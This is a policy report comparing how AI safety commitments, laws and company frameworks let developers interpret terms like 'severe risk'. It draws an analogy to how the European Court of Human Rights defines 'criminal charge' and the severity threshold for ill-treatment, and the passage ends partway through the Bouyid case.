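# How much interpretive latitude developers should get under shared AI safety standards

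## Shared AI safety standards and who interprets them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems increasingly work under shared safety standards, some of which are voluntary promises and others statutes. These standards rely on a few broad terms, such as "severe risk", "catastrophic risk" and "adequately mitigated", and someone has to decide what they mean for a particular model as it nears release. Interpretive latitude is the freedom of a party bound by a shared standard to decide what the standard's terms mean or how they apply to its own case. Under most current standards, AI developers have a good deal of it.

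Developers who signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's "severe risks" are intolerable. A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the protections in place or the setting in which it deploys the model. Two companies can therefore treat similar models differently without breaking the promise. In a hypothetical case set two years later, two signatories each have a model that can coach a person with ordinary laboratory training through part of the work of making a dangerous virus. The first company based its threshold on capability, and its model has crossed it, so the company delays release until outside testers fail to get past the model's protections. The second company sells its model because its threshold is based on expected harm, and its staff estimate that filters and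 account monitoring keep the chance of an attack very small.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety framework is the published document in which it explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for, where its thresholds lie and what it will do when a model crosses one. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework or a law requires action. The action is often a safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk, such as restricting who can use the model, monitoring what they do with it, or protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. The texts use different terms for the risk that these measures address ("severe", "catastrophic", "systemic"), and this report uses "severe risk" for all of them.

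*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. All nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication. They differ on whether there is a supervisor, meaning a body outside the company that can reject the company's reading of the standard.

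### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 on behalf of sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More joined later, bringing the total to twenty by CSIS's count. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

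*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, does not define "severe". Under the procedure it sets out, a company assesses its models, chooses thresholds, explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations it would find intolerable. The company continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

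The company makes every judgement in that sequence. Governments act as advisers, since a company should set its thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". A signatory must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its framework, so it could meet that commitment by saying that none do. A company may change its approach as the science develops, if it explains why publicly.

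Nobody can reject a signatory's reading, but critics can publish bad grades, and some have. CSIS cites the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Such grades measure how well outsiders think a company has performed, not how the company interprets "severe", but they suggest that the same promise has led to rather different practices.

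According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations at the Seoul summit agreed to develop shared thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. CSIS recounts that international meetings have since turned towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Under the Seoul commitments, each company still uses its own thresholds.

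### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and binds companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a developer can rebut the presumption by demonstrating that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The authorities can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

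Once a model falls in this class, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. That detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a separate document that companies may choose to sign. A signatory writes its own safety framework and sets its own risk tiers, so in Europe too the developer drafts the thresholds, though it must justify the risk it accepts.

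Outside testing of the models was hotly debated during the drafting of the Code. Industry objected that requiring it went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired a working group on the Code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS reports that the final Code requires third-party evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find adequate experts.

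Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Act has a regulator. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, working through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and call on a company, under threat of a fine, to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because "systemic risk" is a term of the Act, the Commission can conclude that a company fully followed its own framework and still fell short of the Act's requirements. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not final authority over what the Act means.

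### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The Act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must have a framework. CSIS used May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found three models above the 10^26 threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a developer used, because developers need not publish it.

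California's SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Developers cannot substitute their own definition for the purposes of the Act.

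Next, the developer writes the framework, which must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including safeguards, security, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. Another of the ten is the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act sets no minimum threshold and requires no test. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

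Finally, California's law holds the developer to what it wrote. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and if it fails to comply, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The company still sets its own threshold, the most important line in the law, but ignoring it is illegal in California, whereas under the Seoul commitments the company risks embarrassment.

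SB 53 provides for compliance review, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, but it gives no official an express power to conduct adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, cannot send a framework back for improvement. A developer can also change its threshold without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version of its framework with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

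The statutory definition still has some effect independent of a developer's framework. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer must report certain incidents whatever its framework contains. Employees who assess these risks may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has fully complied with its framework. The Attorney General can also sue over a failure to publish a "compliant document", and could argue that a framework with nothing on cyberattacks, for example, does not qualify. The Act leaves the courts to decide how little a framework can contain and still qualify.

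### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way and require the same frameworks. Developers in New York will therefore also write their own thresholds.

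Enforcement is different because a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and share enforcement with the Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power under the amended Act as "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". An agency that can write rules may settle some questions of meaning in advance, whereas a prosecutor has to wait for a violation. It will become clear only after the Act takes effect whether the department will use its power to address thresholds.

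Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also modelled on California's law. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028. From that date they must also undergo an independent third-party audit, which neither of the other states requires. The auditor will see how a developer has applied its framework but cannot impose penalties. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

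These state laws apply to a developer if people in the state can use its models. In practice, that covers "any major frontier developer in the world", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Congress has passed no equivalent, but all three states have prepared for one by letting developers meet certain duties through federal standards that are at least as demanding. In California, that option covers only incident reporting.

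The case for leaving so much to developers is that they hold most of the expertise and that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. John Bailey makes the second argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, with companies designing their own risk practices and disclosing the grounds for them while public bodies verify the claims. They add that the law should not be the final step.

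In 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November his administration went further and recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. The recommendations, published in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also include independent testing throughout development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These measures would remove some of the latitude that SB 53 left with developers. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations by 2 December, but the legislature had not passed them.

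### The European Court of Human Rights

AI supervisors are new, and most have yet to decide a dispute over what a standard means, whereas the European Court of Human Rights has decided thousands of disputes over the European Convention on Human Rights. Under this 1950 treaty, 46 states now promise to respect the same list of rights. Many of its terms are as open as "severe risk". For example, a state may restrict free expression only where that is "necessary in a democratic society". Each state first applies these terms itself, through its parliament, officials and courts. A person who believes the state got them wrong can complain to the Court after trying the national courts. The Court has the final say on what the Convention means, and its judgments bind the states that are parties to the case. A committee of the member governments then supervises whether the losing state complies.

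For about fifty years, the European Court of Human Rights has had to choose between interpreting the Convention itself and accepting a state's interpretation. It fixes the meaning of certain terms for all states. On other questions it leaves states a margin of appreciation, which is room to judge how a right applies in local conditions. Judges and scholars have argued at length over when that deference makes good use of local knowledge and when it leaves the right with little force. People who write AI standards face a similar choice, and most of them have had little practice making it.

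Each step of the comparison needs checking. The Court supervises governments, which answer to voters and domestic courts, whereas a frontier developer answers first to its owners and may be competing with the other companies that signed the same promise.

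## What a developer can interpret, and how definitions of severe risk differ

A shared standard may leave a developer up to five decisions: what a term means, where the threshold lies, whether a particular model has crossed it, which safeguards are enough, and when to revise the document. It can allow plenty of freedom over one and none over another. California's SB 53, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" for everyone but lets each company set its own threshold. Anyone who wants to widen or narrow developers' latitude has to choose which of these decisions to give them or take away.

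### Five decisions

Small differences in how a term is defined can shift a threshold a long way. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and part of the test is whether the rate of progress has doubled. Suppose an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, from three times as much computing power used three times as efficiently. By "double", Anthropic means two years' progress in one, which is nine times nine, or an 81-fold gain. A reader might instead take it to mean an 18-fold gain in a year, and on that reading the company would reach its threshold much sooner. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers said the wording could be clearer, and described the change as minor.

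Developers also choose where to set their thresholds. The nonprofit METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI had set unusually precise conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The Seoul commitments would have allowed xAI to set the dishonesty limit at 50 per cent or at 10 per cent.

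Next, the developer has to apply the threshold to a model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's staff must decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system has to be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company thought its Astra model might have reached this level. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it, the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI used its latitude cautiously here, since the finding brought stricter requirements and the company had already paused some of its training.

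Developers often have wide latitude in choosing safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but the company can also accept a model if it "otherwise" considers the security adequate. It may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific measures, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the sections on safeguards in OpenAI's 2025 framework generally omit how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting models into tiers by expected harm and specifying in advance which safeguards each tier requires. That would remove much of this latitude, but it would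 require guessing now which safeguards will suit future models.

A company that can revise its framework can change its answers to all of these questions. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provided for updates, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

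OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Axios reported that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. A company that has just tested a model near or at a critical threshold knows more about the danger than it did when it drafted the threshold, but it also has more to gain from changing it. Even once outsiders can read the new text, they will find it hard to tell whether that knowledge or that incentive drove the changes.

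### Breach, exemption and gap

A developer exercises latitude when it chooses between reasonable readings of a standard, and commits a breach when no reasonable reading permits what it did. For example, a company clearly commits a breach if its framework forbids releasing a model above a threshold without safeguards, and it releases one without safeguards that its own staff have placed above that threshold. Real cases are rarely so clear, and a developer and its critics may disagree about whether it interpreted the standard or violated it, as OpenAI and its critics did over the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

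An agreed exemption is different because the standard itself removes the duty. California's law clearly exempts a developer with $400 million in annual revenue from publishing a framework, however dangerous its model. But an exemption can also give a developer latitude. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to skip its assessment of dangerous capabilities for low-risk external releases, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. An internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

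Sometimes a framework has no provision for a developer to interpret. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It has no such tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to address manipulation and to define tiers for every systemic risk they identify, so leaving them out could breach the Code. However, OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code, and the full version may contain the missing tiers.

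### What the texts count as severe

California and New York use the same definition, described earlier. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe risk. Its compliance document covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from one incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the second threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high to give the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety measures cover many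 lesser harms. When it announced the compliance document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic similarly handles California's definition of "catastrophic risk" in a compliance framework separate from its policy. The policy uses the term in what the company calls the plain meaning, with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic sets the scale at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The pandemic killed at least seven million people, more than 100,000 times California's figure of 50 deaths.

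Google DeepMind gives no figure, and its framework's glossary, which runs to several pages, does not define "severe" harm. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for models that could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks causing "significant but not severe harm", but it did not define "significant" either. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower level but objects that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

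Meta's February 2025 framework uses a list of outcomes instead. In the passages METR reproduces, these include the spread of known "medium-impact" biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, a fully automated break-in at a well-protected corporate network, and widespread economic damage from scams. A reader has to work out how many deaths make a weapon "medium-impact".

The EU AI Act also has no casualty figure. It describes systemic risk in terms of a model's reach and its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice names four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that its model has not reached.

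China's approach to grading AI risk depends largely on how people use a system. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most influential AI standards body, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. Its principles call for grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of use, and for matching countermeasures to the grade. The 2025 version used the same criteria and had five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Because two of the three criteria concern use, a developer cannot work out the grade from the model alone. The 2026 framework also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that its drafters consider those norms unsettled.

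### Three imagined incidents

Suppose a developer foresees a real chance that a small group with modest training will use its model as an expert adviser to make and release a biological weapon. The attack could kill 60 people and damage little property, kill 300 and cause $2 billion in property damage, or kill 3,000. The table shows whether each text would count each of these outcomes as severe.

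| Text | 60 deaths | 300 deaths and $2 billion in damage | 3,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, read with the Code of Practice | Yes, as a biological risk | Yes, as a biological risk | Yes, as a biological risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | No | Yes |
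| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | No | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Company decides; perhaps "significant" | Company decides | Company decides; probably "severe" |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Depends on the weapon and the attackers' skill | Depends on the weapon and the attackers' skill | Depends on the weapon and the attackers' skill |
| TC260's Framework 3.0 | Depends on setting, intelligence and scale of use | Depends on setting, intelligence and scale of use | Depends on setting, intelligence and scale of use |

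The middle incident meets California's test on both deaths and damage but falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's "probably not" for 3,000 deaths is a judgement about its examples. An attack of that size could conceivably destabilise governments or economies, which would give the company grounds to call it catastrophic.

However, the companies' frameworks differ less in practice than the table implies, because their staff test what a model can do rather than estimate how many people it would harm. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's nearest equivalent concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could guide the imagined group through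 its attack would probably reach both thresholds, whether the eventual toll was 60 or 3,000. The definition of severe harm matters more earlier, when a company decides which dangers need a threshold. OpenAI's definition gives it little reason to create one for a danger that seems likely to kill a few hundred people at a time.

The definitions also differ in how they treat particular weapons, which a comparison of their numbers alone would not show. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If hackers directed a model step by step while it shut down hospital systems, and 3,000 patients died, the definition read literally would exclude the attack because people supervised it, although a prosecutor could argue that the supervision was not "meaningful". The EU's Code and OpenAI's compliance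 document would both include the attack because they cover models that *enable* large-scale cyberattacks.

California's "single incident" requirement can also exclude harm spread across many events. If criminals used a model to run thousands of separate scams that cost victims $2 billion in total, the losses would probably not count as one incident under the law. Meta's list of outcomes includes this kind of harm.

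### How "all" and "uniquely" narrow a threshold

Drafters can narrow a threshold through wording alone. Under Meta's framework, a model exceeds a threshold only if it has "all" of the enabling capabilities that a threat requires. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours binding safety tests, criticised this wording, arguing that it would exclude a model that helps with one important step.

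A threshold that requires a model to have every enabling capability can miss a large increase in risk. Suppose an attack takes five steps and an untrained person has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If a model raises the chance to 90 per cent for four of the steps but doesn't help with the fifth, the person's chance of completing the attack becomes 0.9^4 × 0.2, or about 13 per cent, which is roughly 400 times higher. The model still does not meet the threshold, because it lacks one of the enabling capabilities.

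Meta's wording has some merit if the missing step is a real barrier. If an untrained person has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of managing the fifth step, the attack is still very unlikely to succeed even with near-perfect help on the other four. Whether the test is sound therefore depends on how hard the missing step is without the model, which the word "all" does not account for. Meta's framework also had lower tiers, defined in METR's extracts by how much help a model gives towards a threat, so a model that did not meet the "all" test might still have been placed in one of them.

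The other word, "uniquely", came from Meta's thresholds, which were based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still meet that test if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help. On a strict reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that neither model was unique.

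Other companies face a milder version of this problem when they choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI measures the help that its model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Amazon's threshold for weapons depends on how much a model adds to "other publicly available research or tools". As public tools improve, a model adds less to them, so it could fall below Amazon's threshold without becoming any less capable. That cannot happen with OpenAI's baseline, because its date is fixed. But a fixed baseline may eventually trigger safeguards against help that anyone can get elsewhere. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, although it can separately take other companies' public models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

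### Differences of substance and of drafting

Two definitions of severe risk differ only in wording unless there is a realistic case in which a developer would have different duties for the same model under each.

Many of the differences in vocabulary do not change the meaning. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", but both mark the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The companies also describe the amateur weapon-maker in similar terms. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree, OpenAI's is a novice with a "basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's is a medium-skilled person with a scientific or technical education. The companies may still test for these capabilities differently, and those tests could matter more than the wording.

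OpenAI's compliance document gives more than 50 fatalities as an example of severe harm but omits the "serious injury" in California's definition. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured another 60 would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. The omission is probably unimportant, because the figure is only an example and OpenAI presents the document as covering catastrophic risks as California defines them. The legal definition also applies regardless of the figure OpenAI uses.

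Developers' frameworks differ substantively in which dangers they cover. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and the risk that a model might undermine human control. Cohere, a Canadian developer, paid more attention to everyday harms such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation as a category from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for misuse. A model that was exceptionally good at changing voters' minds could therefore cross a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework without crossing one in OpenAI's.

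Definitions also differ in what happens when a model meets them, so a lower threshold is not necessarily stricter. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is much lower than OpenAI's "thousands", but it mainly determines which risks a company must write about, assess and report. OpenAI's higher threshold is part of a framework in which the company promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

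OpenAI and Anthropic have each put their own definition of severe risk in one document and California's in another, and this may be the most important difference. California's law requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and OpenAI has named its compliance document as that framework. The compliance document has its own rule against deploying models whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California's Attorney General would probably have a harder case to bring. A developer can therefore partly control which of its promises the state can enforce by choosing which document to name as its legal framework.

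## Terms the European Court of Human Rights defines for itself

A government, like a company that names its own legal framework, can try to control which duties bind it by choosing a label. The European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a "criminal charge" a fair and public hearing before an independent tribunal, along with time and legal help to prepare a defence. If governments could decide for themselves what counted as criminal, they could avoid those duties by calling an offence "disciplinary". The European Court of Human Rights prevented this in 1976 by treating "criminal charge" as an autonomous concept, which means the Court defines the term itself, whatever label national law uses.

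### When a punishment counts as criminal

The Court's *Case of Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976) concerned five conscripts whose commanding officers had punished them for breaches of military discipline. Engel, a sergeant on sick leave, had been away from home at a meeting of the conscripts' association, and then ignored the resulting punishments. Van der Wiel had come back four hours late after his car broke down. De Wit had driven a jeep irresponsibly. Dona and Schul had helped to edit a journal that their superiors thought would undermine discipline, and each received three months in a disciplinary unit, where they were locked in a cell at night.

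The Dutch government argued that none of the five had faced a criminal charge. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, agreed, but the Court disagreed. It reasoned that if states could freely label offences disciplinary, the right to a fair trial "would be subordinated to their sovereign will".

The Court set out three criteria for deciding whether a charge is criminal. The first, how national law classifies the offence, is only a starting point. The second, the nature of the offence, matters more, and a state may normally use disciplinary law against a soldier who breaks a rule about the running of the army. The third is the severity of the penalty the accused risks, because the Court's supervision would usually be illusory if it ignored this.

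The severity of the penalty decided the case. Van der Wiel had faced four days of "light arrest", which left him free to move around the barracks when off duty. Engel had faced two days of stricter arrest, which the Court considered too short to be criminal. De Wit, Dona and Schul had each risked months in a disciplinary unit, so their charges were criminal. An appeal had reduced De Wit's punishment to twelve days of a milder arrest, but the Court considered the penalty he had originally risked. The Netherlands had breached the Convention in these three cases because its military court had heard them in private. It had to give the men the protections of a criminal trial, but it did not have to prosecute them under criminal law.

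The Court added that its independent definition of "criminal" operates "one way only". A state can generally classify more conduct as criminal, which extends the protections to more people, without having to justify that choice to the Court. An AI standard with a similar rule would let a developer treat more risks as severe than the standard required, but not fewer.

The Court fixed the meaning of one term in the same judgment, but it left states a "considerable margin of appreciation", or room to judge for themselves, over whether officers and privates should receive different disciplinary punishments.

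The Court still uses the *Engel* criteria. Its Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, restated the reasoning behind them in a 2020 case against Iceland, according to legalblog.ie's *Criminal Matter*. The Court also defines "property" and "civil rights and obligations" for itself. Gerards and Senden (2009), in *The structure of fundamental rights and the European Court of Human Rights*, explain why with a hypothetical example. If each country defined "property" for itself, a Swede might be able to take a social security claim to the Court while a Finn with the same claim could not.

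### How severe ill-treatment must be

Article 3 of the Convention bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. Many Convention rights allow exceptions for good reasons, but Article 3 allows none, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government accused under it cannot defend harsh treatment by arguing that it saved lives, but can argue that the treatment did not reach the "minimum level of severity" the Court requires. This threshold is the closest legal parallel to "severe risk" in AI standards, because it is a general term with no number attached and has heavy consequences for anyone who crosses it.

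The Court decides where that line is. Dean Spielmann, who later presided over one of the main Article 3 cases, wrote in 2012 that the margin of appreciation is "virtually inexistent" for rights of this kind (quoted in *The margin of appreciation doctrine*, 2015). In drawing the line, the Court considers how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and health. It may also consider the purpose of the treatment, how tense the situation was and how vulnerable the victim was.

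An early test came from Northern Ireland, where police used five interrogation techniques on fourteen people in 1971. They made detainees stand against a wall for hours with their weight on their fingers, hooded them, played a continuous loud hissing noise, and deprived them of sleep and food. Two men whose cases the Commission examined in detail each spent 20 to 30 hours at the wall over four or five days. They lost weight and developed acute psychiatric symptoms. Ireland's case against the United Kingdom produced the Court's first judgment in a dispute between two member states, according to the Council of Europe's *Court's first inter-state judgment*.

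The European Court of Human Rights (1978) ruled that the interrogation techniques were inhuman and degrading but not torture, a word it reserved for deliberate treatment causing "very serious and cruel suffering". The Commission had called them torture, and the British government did not contest that conclusion before the Court, but the Court still made its own assessment. A supervisor that defines a term for itself may therefore choose the more lenient reading.

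The judges also disagreed among themselves, reaching three different answers on the same facts. Evrigenis (1978), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Evrigenis*, considered the techniques torture, while Judge Fitzmaurice voted against even the finding of inhuman and degrading treatment. Having a court define the term did not remove the disagreement, but it produced one answer that bound the government.

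The 1978 judgment also describes treatment that fell below the threshold. At Ballykinler, an army camp, police and soldiers held dozens of people in extreme discomfort and made them do painful exercises. A local court had awarded one of them £300, the most it could. The European Court called the practice "discreditable and reprehensible" but found no breach of Article 3. Treatment could therefore be illegal under national law without being severe enough to breach Article 3.

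Critics object that the line between torture and lesser ill-treatment gave governments a way to defend abuse. EachOther's *The Five Techniques* reports that the George W. Bush administration cited the techniques in memos justifying its treatment of prisoners, and that British soldiers used them again in Iraq in 2003, leading to the death of a detainee, Baha Mousa. The United States is not a party to the Convention, which bans inhuman treatment as absolutely as torture and so allows no such defence. But this history shows that a finding that conduct falls just below the gravest category can serve as a defence elsewhere. Ireland later asked the Court to revise its judgment in light of new evidence, but the Court refused in 2018, according to a note on *Ireland v. The United Kingdom*.

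By then the Court had become stricter in other cases. French police arrested Ahmed Selmouni in 1991 during a drug investigation and held him for almost three days. The Court's *Case of Selmouni v. France* (1999) reports that a forensic doctor listed more than twenty injuries and concluded that they dated from about the time he was in custody. Selmouni told investigators that officers had beaten him with something like a baseball bat, urinated on him and threatened him with a blowlamp.

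In 1978, the European Court of Human Rights classed severe beatings at Palace Barracks, an interrogation centre in Northern Ireland, as inhuman treatment but not torture. In *Selmouni v France* (1999), it found that the police had tortured Selmouni. It described the Convention as a "living instrument" and said that acts it had once called inhuman and degrading "could be classified differently in future", because rising standards of human rights protection called for "greater firmness". The facts of the two cases are not identical, although the police were trying to extract confessions in both, but in the later judgment the Court openly allowed for a lower threshold for torture.

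The next big change concerned the least severe treatment that Article 3 prohibits. *Case of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) began with two brothers who lived next to a Brussels police station. Saïd Bouyid, then a minor, complained that an officer had slapped him in 2003 as he protested about his arrest for refusing to show his identity card. Mohamed Bouyid complained that another officer had slapped him two months later, after telling him not to lean on a desk. Doctors recorded redness on one brother's cheek and bruising on the other's. The officers denied slapping them. In 2013 a panel of seven judges unanimously found no breach of Article 3.

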